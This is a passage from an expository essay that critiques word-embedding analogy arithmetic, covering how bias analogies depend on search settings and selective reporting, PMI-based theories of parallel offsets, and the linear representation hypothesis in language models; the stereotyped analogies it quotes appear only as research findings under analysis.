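| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
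| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The original settings, 50,000 words and a limit of 1.0, give "midwife". ("Nurse midwife" is a single entry in the vocabulary.) Tightening the limit to 0.9 gives "nurse", and 0.8 gives "doctors", which Nissim and colleagues consider not biased at all.

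The answer changes down a column because the formula returns whichever word within the distance limit best fits the direction, regardless of how far away it is. Loosening the limit makes more distant words eligible, and one of them may fit better. In the 50,000-word column, the answer changes from "doctors" to "nurse", then to "midwife", and finally to "woman". When the input words are allowed, the formula returns "doctor" at a limit of 0.5 or less and "she" at a limit of 1.5 or more.

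The size of the vocabulary matters just as much. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so the cutoff of 50,000 excluded it. With a cutoff of 52,000, it would have ranked first at all five limits, as it does with the 100,000-word vocabulary.

There is no evidence that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose a round number like 50,000 to keep "gynecologist" out. But they gave no reason for the choice, and analogy questions of this kind have no correct answers that could be used to tune the settings. A researcher could, in good faith, try several combinations of settings and keep the one whose output looked most meaningful, which in a study of bias may well be the most biased.

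The distance limit removes words that are too far from the input word, as the published version of the paper by Nissim and colleagues correctly explains. Their early draft claimed that it removes words that are too close, and so skips harmless answers. For "she is to lovely as he is to what?", the 2016 paper reported "brilliant", which ranked only tenth in an unrestricted offset search, well behind "magnificent". The pair formula can still pass over near words such as "magnificent", but only because nearness does not raise a word's score.

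### Choosing the question

Small changes of wording can also push a famous answer far down the ranking. When Nissim and colleagues asked about "computer programmer" and allowed the input words as answers, "homemaker" came second, behind "computer programmer" itself. It ranked 165th for "programmer", 13,374th for "coder" and 56,646th for "hacker". These words are not exact synonyms, but if the original answer reflected a general association between programming and men, one would expect "homemaker" to rank higher than 165th when only the word "computer" was dropped.

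In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences that Americans had posted on Reddit. They used analogies to show that the resulting vectors were biased, and extended the 2016 paper's method for reducing bias to categories with more than two groups, such as race and religion.

Nissim and colleagues discovered that the analogy in the title came from a query run backwards, which Manzini and colleagues confirmed to them. The intended question was "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?", for which the program should search near

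criminal − black + caucasian.

Instead, it searched near

criminal − caucasian + black,

which answers "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" "Police" was one of the answers to this second question. By the reasoning of the paper, the result should have counted as evidence of bias against white people, but the paper presented it as evidence of bias against black people.

The accident was in effect a control experiment, like Linzen's test with the opposite offset. The search moved in exactly the wrong direction and still produced an analogy that seemed to confirm the hypothesis. Presumably "police" came up because it often occurs in the same texts as "criminal", whichever group the question mentions. If a search and its opposite can both yield a publishable example, the example is very weak evidence about the vectors.

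Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned of something similar three years earlier. They noted in their appendix that when the answer is very similar to b, the standard method usually produces two opposing analogies, such as "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" and "black is to police as caucasian is to criminal".

Manzini and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of NAACL, a major conference on language technology, in June 2019. In two later versions, they corrected the direction of the queries and gave new examples but kept the title. Examples from the second version reached a wide audience when the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed them in the opening speech at its 2019 conference.

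Some questions in the third version were also flawed because they already contained the stereotype. One pairs "greedy" with "jew" and asks for the word that goes with "muslim". Nissim and colleagues ask what an unbiased answer to such a question could possibly be.

### Choosing which answer to report

The search returns a ranked list, and the researcher decides how far down to look. As a precaution, Manzini and colleagues trained five sets of vectors on the same text and kept only analogies that appeared in all five. They then reversed each analogy and dropped it if the original word was not among the ten best answers. These checks reduce the risk of reporting an analogy that arose by chance in one training run. But the paper prints six of the surviving analogies without giving the total or the number that were harmless, so readers cannot calculate a rate as they can for the 2016 paper.

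Nissim and colleagues looked for the reported words in the same five sets of vectors, using the offset method with input words allowed. These are all 12 analogies from the second and third versions:

| Version | Question | Reported answer | Its average position | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | caucasian : lawful :: black : ? | criminal | 2.0 | lawful |
| Second | asian : yuppie :: caucasian : ? | hillbilly | 5.0 | yuppie |
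| Second | black : killer :: asian : ? | engineer | 5.2 | addict |
| Second | jew : liberal :: christian : ? | conservative | 2.0 | liberal |
| Second | jew : journalist :: muslim : ? | terrorist | 1.6 | terrorist |
| Second | muslim : regressive :: christian : ? | conservative | 9.2 | regressive |
| Third | black : homeless :: caucasian : ? | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless |
| Third | caucasian : hillbilly :: asian : ? | suburban | 60.6 | hillbilly |
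| Third | asian : laborer :: black : ? | landowner | 3.0 | laborer |
| Third | jew : greedy :: muslim : ? | powerless | 8.8 | greedy |
| Third | christian : familial :: muslim : ? | warzone | 7,172 | familial |
| Third | muslim : uneducated :: christian : ? | intellectually | 16.6 | uneducated |

Some of these results reflect much worse on the paper than others. "Criminal" came second to the input word "lawful", so it would be the top answer under the usual rule of excluding input words. "Terrorist" came first, ahead even of "journalist". That result didn't depend on the exclusion rule or on picking from the list, and is hard to see as harmless.

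In three of the six analogies from the second version, Manzini and colleagues passed over several permitted words to reach the one they reported. In the third version, four of the six reported words were outside the top ten. Manzini and colleagues did not make clear which search method they used, so Nissim and colleagues tried the offset method, 3CosMul and the pair formula. No method reproduced more than two of the six analogies, even when any word in the top ten counted as a match.

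The table, if anything, favours Manzini and colleagues. In the early draft, Nissim and colleagues tested the second version's analogies in both directions, and for each one the published table uses the direction in which the reported word ranked higher. For "black is to killer as asian is to what?", "engineer" was seventh in the draft's test. For "asian is to engineer as black is to what?", "killer" was 39th, behind words that included "operator", "technician", "welder" and "navigator", as well as "thief". Someone arguing that the vectors were free of prejudice could have reported "technician" just as selectively.

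Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth-ranked answer also print the nine above it. They thank Manzini, and Chang and Kalai from the 2016 paper, for exchanging ideas, but this does not mean that the three accepted the criticisms.

The Manzini paper's main proposal, a method for reducing bias, does not depend on the analogies. The paper measures bias by the average cosine distance between words for groups, such as "church" and "mosque", and words such as "violent" that should have no connection with them. This measure avoids picking answers from a list, but it doesn't compare the groups with one another, so it would register bias even if "violent" were equally close to every religion.

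### Man is to apple as woman is to apples

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested the Google News vectors on "man is to apple as woman is to what?", a question that has nothing to do with gender. The offset method, with the usual exclusion rule, returned "apples".

"Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues reason, as Linzen does, that when a and a* are this close, the search tends to return a word similar to b. They tested this on 550 word pairs from the Google analogy test set, leaving out the gender category. For each pair x and y, they asked "man is to x as woman is to what?" The search returned y 22% of the time, and 76% when y was the plural of x, so the answer to a man–woman question evidently need not have anything to do with gender.

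Zhang and colleagues conclude that "homemaker" is the answer for "computer programmer" because the two terms are similar, not because of gender bias. The terms have a similarity of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs. But this conclusion goes further than the evidence. A similarity of 0.50 helps explain how "homemaker" could be a candidate, but not why it ranked above all the others. It is lower than the 0.65 between "king" and "queen" and the average of 0.62 for the 550 pairs.

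The offset from "man" to "woman" is not negligible either, as Rasa's fastText example showed. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the she–he direction, "homemaker" was the most female, so the offset very probably raised its score. The nearest-neighbour baseline would show whether the offset changed the answer, by checking whether "homemaker" is already the permitted word closest to "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

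They apply the same argument to the 2016 pair formula, which they say just returns similar words. They give its distance condition as exactly 1, when it is 1 or less. More importantly, similarity only decides which pairs are eligible, and the formula then ranks those pairs by direction. A search for similar words alone would be unlikely to produce a list in which crowd workers judged nearly half the pairs appropriate to gender.

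### Evidence of bias that needs no analogy

None of these critics thinks word vectors are free of prejudice. Nissim and colleagues write that "embeddings *do* encode human biases" and cite work that measures those biases in other ways.

The simplest way to measure gender stereotypes in word vectors is to see where words lie along a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected a list of occupations onto she − he and found a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The occupations' positions in the Google News vectors also had a correlation of 0.81 with their positions in a set of GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern was not limited to one training text or method. This test does not involve searching for a nearest word, and it covers the whole list instead of the most striking cases.

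Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured associations using sets of words. If X is a set of female words and Y a set of male ones, the association of a word w is

average of cos(w, x) over X − average of cos(w, y) over Y.

This measure gives a neutral word a score of zero, so unlike the pair formula, it can show that a word has no bias. Nissim and colleagues praise Caliskan and colleagues for also checking their results against the numbers of men and women in different jobs. Such a check helps show whether an association in the vectors matches anything outside them.

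These measures have problems too. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them on 320 professions, using ten pairs of gendered words such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. When they used the projection, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Measured with she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

So a single word's score, like a single analogy, is weak evidence about that word. A correlation across hundreds of occupations is more reliable because errors on individual words partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also tested the Caliskan measure, but with only one word in each set, which makes it equivalent to the projection. Larger sets should make the measure more stable, for the same reason that averaging ten offsets made analogies more accurate in 2013, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

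In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured a word's bias by its neighbours instead. They took the 100 words nearest to it from a list of supposedly gender-neutral words, and subtracted the share that lean male from the share that lean female. They used this measure to examine the 2016 paper's remedy for bias, which removes the gender direction from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral.

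The remedy worked well when judged by analogies. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". But Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar gender associations before the treatment still clustered together after it, so analogies can miss bias as well as exaggerate it. Manzini and colleagues found the same clustering for race and religion when they applied this test to their own treated vectors.

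## Why word vectors have roughly parallel offsets at all

Some offsets, such as those of plurals and verb endings, do point in similar directions, so neither the exclusion rule nor a shortage of competing words accounts for all of these results. Since word2vec learns only which words occur near each other, this regularity must come from how people use words in text and how training compresses these patterns of co-occurrence.

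### The table behind word2vec

Imagine picking a word at random from a large text, and then picking one of its neighbours within a few places. The co-occurrence probability P(w, c) is the chance of getting the word w and the neighbour c. P(w) and P(c) are the chances of getting each of them whatever the other one is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the first number with the other two:

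PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))].

Suppose "king" accounts for one pick in 10,000 and "crown" for one neighbour in 50,000. By chance alone, the pair would occur once in 500 million picks. If it occurs once in 10 million in the text, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. The PMI is 0 when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. Church, who later criticised the Google analogy test set, introduced this measure to language research with Patrick Hanks in 1990.

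In a second paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec's training aims at PMI without ever computing it. Take one pair of words, w and c, and let x be the dot product v(w) · u(c). Training raises x each time the pair occurs in the text, and lowers it each time the program draws c as a false neighbour of w. With k false neighbours for every true one, the first happens in proportion to P(w, c) and the second in proportion to k P(w) P(c). So for this pair, training tries to maximise

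P(w, c) log σ(x) + k P(w) P(c) log σ(−x),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the model's probability that the pair is genuine. The upward and downward pulls balance when

P(w, c) σ(−x) = k P(w) P(c) σ(x).

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals exp(x), the balance point is

x = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Word2vec in effect factorises a matrix with a row for every word w, a column for every neighbour c, and the value PMI(w, c) − log k in each cell. This means it fits two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the matrix. The constant log k doesn't affect analogies, because subtracting one row from another removes it.

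The match is only approximate. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of nearly 36 billion cells, and vectors with a few hundred entries cannot fit them all. Training fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. With five false neighbours per true one, the vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 36% when they had 500 entries and by 7% when they had 1,000.

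### A parallelogram made from counts

Each word's row in the PMI table is itself a long vector. The difference between two rows has a simple form, because P(w, c) / P(w) is P(c | w), the probability that a neighbour of w is c:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [P(c | king) / P(c | man)].

So if

P(c | king) / P(c | man) = P(c | queen) / P(c | woman)

for every neighbour c, then the offsets king − man and queen − woman are identical, and the four rows form an exact parallelogram. This is the "questionable assumption" of Migdał's essay, applied to royalty instead of kittens.

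Here are some invented counts that satisfy it, for five neighbours out of every 100,000 words found near each of the four:

| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | king ÷ man | queen ÷ woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 2 | 2 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| he | 800 | 200 | 400 | 100 | ½ | ½ |
| she | 100 | 800 | 50 | 400 | ½ | ½ |
| shop | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | ¼ | ¼ |
| hive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

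Base-2 logarithms keep the numbers simple because they count doublings. Both king − man and queen − woman are (5, −1, −1, −2, 0). Both woman − man and queen − king are (0, −2, 3, 0, 0). For the offsets to match, "queen" only has to differ from "woman" by the same factors that separate "king" from "man".

But people also write about queen bees. Suppose "hive" occurs 64 times near "queen" instead of once, and the other counts stay the same. (In real text, the sentences about bees would also dilute the royal ones.) The offset queen − king becomes (0, −2, 3, 0, 6), while woman − man is still (0, −2, 3, 0, 0). The angle between the two offsets increases from zero to 59 degrees. The point king − man + woman is now 6 units from "queen", 5.6 from "woman" and only 3.6 from "king", so a search by distance can return "queen" only if it excludes both "king" and "woman".

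A real row has many thousands of entries, so one odd neighbour affects the result less than it does in this example. Still, the example shows how Sanderson's guess about the other uses of "queen" could be right. The arithmetic should fail for words with several meanings, and also for rare words, because their counts are small. If a neighbour appears once near one word and twice near another, the difference may be chance, but it changes the logarithm as much as any other doubling.

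### Paraphrase as an explanation

The ratio condition describes what the text would have to be like, but not why. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) tried to derive the pattern from what the words mean, using the idea of a paraphrase. By their definition, "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if every word is as likely to appear around "king" as around places where "man" and "royal" appear together. One set of words can paraphrase another in the same way, and for king − man + woman = queen, the sets are {king, woman} and {queen, man}.

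The derivation starts from the probability of finding c near both "king" and "woman". By the ordinary rules of probability,

log [P(c | king, woman) / P(c)] = PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c) + D(c) − T,

where D(c) and T correct for the fact that the two words may not occur independently:

D(c) = log [P(king, woman | c) / (P(king | c) P(woman | c))],

T = log [P(king, woman) / (P(king) P(woman))].

The set {queen, man} has an equation of the same form, with corrections D′(c) and T′. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

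PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + R(c) + [D(c) − D′(c)] − [T − T′],

where R(c) = log [P(c | queen, man) / P(c | king, woman)].

R is the paraphrase error, which is zero if the two sets have exactly the same surroundings. The bracket with the Ds is the conditional independence error. It measures how much more often "king" and "woman" occur together near c than they would by chance, compared with "queen" and "man". The last bracket is the independence error, which makes the same comparison over the whole text, so it is the same for every c.

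Allen and Hospedales point out that the two independence errors are differences between similar quantities, so they may largely cancel. If the paraphrase error is also small, the parallelogram follows. On this theory, the arithmetic should fail when the two sets appear in different contexts, or when the words in one set are much more strongly associated with each other than the words in the other. It can also succeed by accident, if large errors cancel or if the compression into short vectors discards them.

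The equation is an identity, so it holds for any four words, even "man", "gravel", "king" and "Tuesday", as long as none of the probabilities is zero. It can explain real analogies only if their errors are small. Allen and Hospedales plotted the errors for one case, king − man + woman, and found that their sum was smallest for "queen". But that sum is, by construction, the gap between the computed point and the word, so a small sum shows that "queen" is near the point without showing that paraphrase is the reason.

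### Testing the paraphrase theory

Fournier and Dunbar (2021) measured the errors on a larger scale in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. They used 100 million characters of Wikipedia, the same text as in the king and queen plot, to count co-occurrences and train word2vec.

They first checked the theory's assumption that word2vec's short vectors are close to a linear compression of the long PMI rows. A linear compression preserves sums, so a parallelogram in the rows would remain a parallelogram in the short vectors. They compared each word's actual vector with the one a linear compression would give. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the average correlation was 0.64. "King" had one of the highest correlations, at 0.825. They accepted that this might be linear enough.

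The paraphrases did much worse. The theory relies on passages where "king" and "woman" occur close together, and such passages are rare. Only 16% of the word sets that the BATS questions require ever appeared together within a window of five words, and the error terms are undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, answered BATS questions about as well as expected.

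Allen and Hospedales had anticipated the gaps and assumed a text and window large enough to fill them. In their defense, a true probability exists even where a small sample contains no examples. So Fournier and Dunbar also examined the sets that did occur. For each set, they ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how closely they paraphrased it. If paraphrase explained the arithmetic, the pair that completes the analogy should be near the top. Its average rank was 727,000 in the best category and 52 million in the worst, and it still ranked very low when compared only with pairs that shared a word with it.

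In many categories the median rank was between two and four million, in the top few per cent. Paraphrase and analogy are therefore probably related, though estimates from so small a text are noisy. But the offset method often picks the one right word from a whole vocabulary, and a measure that ranks millions of other pairs higher can hardly explain that. The theory also requires information that word2vec lacks, because a paraphrase depends on how three words occur together and word2vec learns from two at a time.

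### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory that needs only pairs of words. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. The resulting structure is like the cube on which Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed their kinship terms in 1973, but with many more dimensions.

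Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest version of the model, attribute number k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1. It multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by 1 + s_k if they agree on the attribute and by 1 − s_k if they differ. The ratio P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) is the product of these factors over all the attributes.

The ratio condition follows because "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, so dividing P(c | queen) by P(c | king) cancels every factor except the one for gender. If c is a feminine word, the ratio is (1 + s) / (1 − s), where s is the strength of gender. The ratio is the same for "woman" and "man" because it doesn't depend on royalty.

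Korchinski and colleagues work through a case with two attributes, using "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". With invented strengths of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, "king" and "queen" appear together (1 + 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, because they agree on royalty and differ on gender. "Man" and "queen" differ on both, so they appear together (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 times as often as chance predicts.

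A table of such ratios breaks down into patterns, or eigenvectors, each of which gives every word a number. Each pattern has a weight, its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. To make vectors with K entries, one keeps the K patterns with the greatest weights. Here there are four patterns: a constant, one for royalty, one for gender, and one for the product of the two. Their weights are 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, and they give the words these coordinates:

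| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | −0.95 |

Vectors with two entries encode royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" have the same vector. With three entries, the parallelogram is exact, so king − man + woman gives the vector for "queen". With a fourth entry, the parallelogram is no longer exact, and the computed point is 1.26 from "queen" and 1.10 from "king".

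Taking the logarithm of the table removes the problem because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each attribute contributes its own term. Korchinski and colleagues prove that in their model, vectors made from the full PMI table form exact parallelograms, whatever the strengths of the attributes.

### Four observations and one model

The theory would be close to circular if it stopped there, because assuming independent attributes is almost the same as assuming the ratio condition. Its value lies in the other facts it explains, and Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain four.

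Researchers had noticed that the few patterns with the greatest weights already separate words by meaning and are enough for some analogies to work. In the model, the weight of a single attribute is proportional to its strength, and the weight of a product of two attributes is proportional to the product of their strengths. Strengths are below 1, so when they are small and similar, single attributes have greater weights than products.

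Accuracy also rises as the vectors get longer, then levels off. In the model, each added entry can bring in another attribute, as the third entry brought in gender above, until all the attributes are present. Different relations should therefore start to work at different lengths, as the categories of the Google analogy test set do in vectors the researchers made from Wikipedia.

The third observation is that PMI works better than the same ratios without the logarithm. On the Wikipedia data, the vectors made with the logarithm were more accurate, and their accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The reason is the one in the small example: without the logarithm, longer vectors take in products of attributes, which bend the parallelograms. (The formula that Korchinski and colleagues print for accuracy has no exclusion rule, and they don't say whether their program used one on the Wikipedia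 vectors. The levels they report depend on this, though the comparison between the two tables probably does not.)

In 2020 Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence in which the two words of a related pair, such as "king" and "queen", occurred together. Surprisingly, the analogies still worked, so they evidently don't depend on the paired words appearing in the same sentence.

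The model explains why analogies survive when the co-occurrence counts for related pairs are removed. The gender of "king" affects how often it occurs with every other gendered word, so deleting its co-occurrences with "queen" changes only one cell in a long row. Across the whole table, the disturbance grows at most with the square root of the vocabulary size, while the weights of the attribute patterns grow in proportion to the vocabulary size, so the patterns barely change when the vocabulary is large. Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the cells for related pairs in the Wikipedia table and found very little loss of accuracy. This is also consistent with the suspicion of Finley and colleagues that common words such as "she" and "her" account for most of the effect.

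An earlier theory, by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that the important patterns would then all have the same weight, whereas the measured weights vary widely.

Their own assumptions are unrealistic too. The basic model has a word for every possible combination of attributes, so English would need a single word for each mixture of royal, feminine, plural and edible. They therefore tested a version with 12 attributes, keeping only 15% of the words and adding random noise. The parallelograms still appeared as long as the vectors had at least 12 entries. With noise, though, very long vectors do worse because their extra entries start to capture the noise.

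The model implies that a relation won't work if the vectors have too few dimensions to include its attribute, or if it doesn't change the same attribute in every pair. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" have the same attributes, so only noise separates them. Pairs of opposites reverse different attributes, such as height for "up" and "down" and temperature for "hot" and "cold", so they share no offset. Synonyms and opposites are among the relations on which the method did worst. Korchinski and colleagues note that their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank".

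Offsets can also fail to be parallel when attributes interact. If being female changes a word's usual context in one way for royalty and another for commoners, even the logarithm will contain a product of the two attributes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found the same problem in small trained networks, where an interaction between two concepts, such as shape and colour, keeps the offsets from becoming parallel.

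### What the compression keeps

The proof concerns the PMI table rather than word2vec itself, and compressing that table directly works very badly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared several ways of making 200-entry vectors from two billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec got 68.0% of the Google questions right. The standard compression method, which minimises the squared error over all the cells, got 8.4% right when applied to the PMI table.

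The culprits are pairs of words that hardly ever meet. As the ratio r = P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) approaches zero, its logarithm heads for minus infinity, and the compression spends its few entries on fitting these extreme cells. Karkada and colleagues showed that a close approximation of word2vec compresses a different table, with the value

2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

in each cell. For a pair that meets twice as often as chance predicts, this is 0.67, and the PMI is 0.69. At a ratio of 50, it is 1.92 against 3.91. For a pair that never meets, it is −2 instead of minus infinity. Compressing this table by the standard method gave 66.3%, almost as good as word2vec.

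Levy and Goldberg had suspected that word2vec beat the standard compression on analogies because it gives frequent pairs more influence. The newer result suggests that such weighting is not essential once the extreme values are limited. This is also consistent with the finding that logarithms help, because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which stops any cell from falling below about −4.6. But the squashed values no longer split exactly into one term per attribute, so for word2vec itself the theory supports only approximate parallelograms.

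How close to parallel the offsets are varies by relation. Karkada and colleagues compared the offsets of about 30 pairs at a time, such as went − going, and found that they behave like one shared vector plus random noise. If so, the cosine of 0.44 between woman − man and queen − king in the Google News vectors would mean that the shared vector makes up roughly 44% of each offset's squared length. The noise would also explain why averaging ten offsets helped in 2013. The arithmetic should fail where the noise overwhelms the shared vector, and the ratio of the shared vector to the noise did roughly predict which relations scored well.

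As the vectors gain dimensions, they first pick up more of the shared part and later mostly noise. Accuracy can stay high even then because, as Karkada and colleagues explain, the added dimensions leave more room between words. "Tokyo" may therefore remain the closest candidate to Japan + (Paris − France) even though the computed point has moved farther from it.

### Relations that are not parallelograms

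Many differences in meaning, such as the time of year, vary continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to these differences in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. When it depends only on that distance, the patterns in the table are waves, and the two with the greatest weights arrange the months in a circle.

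When the months are evenly spaced around a circle, the offset from each month to the next points in a different direction. If January is at 0 degrees, February at 30, and so on, the step from January to February is opposite to the step from July to August. For "January is to February as July is to what?", the point July + February − January lies at about 156 degrees. June is at 150 degrees and August at 210, so the nearest month is June instead of the correct answer, August. The method fails even though the vectors contain the order of the months perfectly, because moving to the next month requires a 30-degree turn, which is not the same as adding a fixed offset.

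The months stay in the right order around the circle even without data on how often they appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues tested this by blanking out every co-occurrence of one month with another in a table made from Wikipedia, then using vectors with 1,000 entries. They left out "May" because it has other uses, as "queen" does. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too, and each month's place in the circle comes from how often it appears with such words.

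Nested categories produce another shape. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in a hierarchy of concepts, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to occur together more often than distant ones. They proved that, given this, the main patterns split the hierarchy from the top down, with one separating plants from animals and later ones separating birds from fish and flowers from trees. Along the direction that separates birds from fish, the step from "animal" to "bird" is the reverse of the step from "animal" to "fish". So no single offset can represent "is a kind of", even in vectors that represent the whole hierarchy accurately.

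## Whether the example supports the linear representation hypothesis in language models

The circle of months shows that vectors can record a relation accurately without giving it a fixed offset. This complicates the linear representation hypothesis, because researchers use that name for several different claims. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

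- Parallel offsets: word pairs that differ in one concept, such as man–woman and king–queen, all differ in the same direction.
- Linear readout: a weighted sum of a vector's entries reveals the concept, for example whether a text is in French.
- Steering: adding a fixed vector to the network's internal state changes that concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

The king and queen example bears only on parallel offsets.

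### Why one claim is not evidence for another

Suppose that man = (0, 0), woman = (1, 10), king = (0, 10) and queen = (1, 0). The first coordinate is 0 for the men and 1 for the women, so a readout that uses only that coordinate always gets the gender right. But the offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, 10) and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (1, −10), which is nearly the opposite direction.

Word vectors can satisfy the analogy even when no linear readout can separate the female words from the male ones. If each word is represented by a single number, with man = 0, woman = 1, king = 5 and queen = 6, both offsets are 1, but no cutoff puts woman and queen on one side and man and king on the other. Comparing the words within each pair would show which one is female, but a readout has to classify each vector on its own.

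Steering depends on what the network does with the vector afterwards. If later layers don't use a coordinate, gender can be read from it even though changing it has no effect on the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between forming a representation and using it. The analogy search can't test use, because it looks up the word nearest to the sum and never feeds the sum into a network.

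### How research papers cite the 2013 result

The name "linear representation hypothesis" is more recent than the idea. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found five papers up to 2022 that used the phrase, one of them a 1976 paper about how people picture numbers on a line. By December 2025 there were 612. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard of how small networks can store more features than they have dimensions.

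Elhage and colleagues list the king and queen equation first among the results that motivated their thinking. They cite the Microsoft paper for it, write that word vectors "appear to have directions which correspond to semantic properties", and add "but see" with a reference to Levy and Goldberg. The warning is fair because Levy and Goldberg showed that the search can return "queen" because it is similar to "king" and "woman", whether or not the four word vectors form a parallelogram. A few pages later, Elhage and colleagues use the equation again, without the warning, to illustrate directions for gender and royalty.

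The main arguments for the linear representation hypothesis don't depend on word vectors. Most of a network's computation is multiplying vectors by matrices, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored another way would take several layers to extract. This is a reason to expect any such network to represent features as directions.

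Other papers use the example more loosely. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a scholarly overview, states that the sum gives a vector closest to "queen" and does not mention the exclusion rule. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) lists word embeddings and large language models together as places where researchers have observed linear representations. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), a theoretical paper, compares a transformer's method of recalling facts to "France – Paris + Poland = Warsaw". The signs on France and Paris are reversed, so the printed sum starts at Poland and moves away from the capitals.

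Park and colleagues are more exact. They cite the 2013 result only for parallel offsets, which they say researchers have "argued empirically". They cite later work on language models for readouts and steering.

### A test that needs no nearest word

The last step of a language model looks much like skip-gram. The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and it has a word vector γ(y) for each token y that it could produce next. The probability of y is

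P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(z)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The context vector changes with the text, but the word vectors are static. So even a transformer has one vector for "queen" at its output, and Park and colleagues looked for parallel offsets among these vectors.

By their definition, gender has a linear representation in the word vectors if there is a vector g such that, for every male–female pair,

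γ(queen) − γ(king) = α g, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the offsets must have the same direction but can differ in length. This avoids the problem of the unconstrained test, which can fail because one offset is shorter than another.

Exactly parallel offsets would guarantee a readout at this point in the model. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum, which leaves

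log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · g.

The same direction g therefore distinguishes "queen" from "king", "woman" from "man", and so on, in any context. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for steering. Suppose a vector l has a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Adding l to the context vector then makes the female word more likely without affecting those other concepts.

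These proofs connect the three claims only in the last layer. Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite the proofs to support claims about earlier layers, where most experiments find that readouts and steering work best.

#### The choice of inner product

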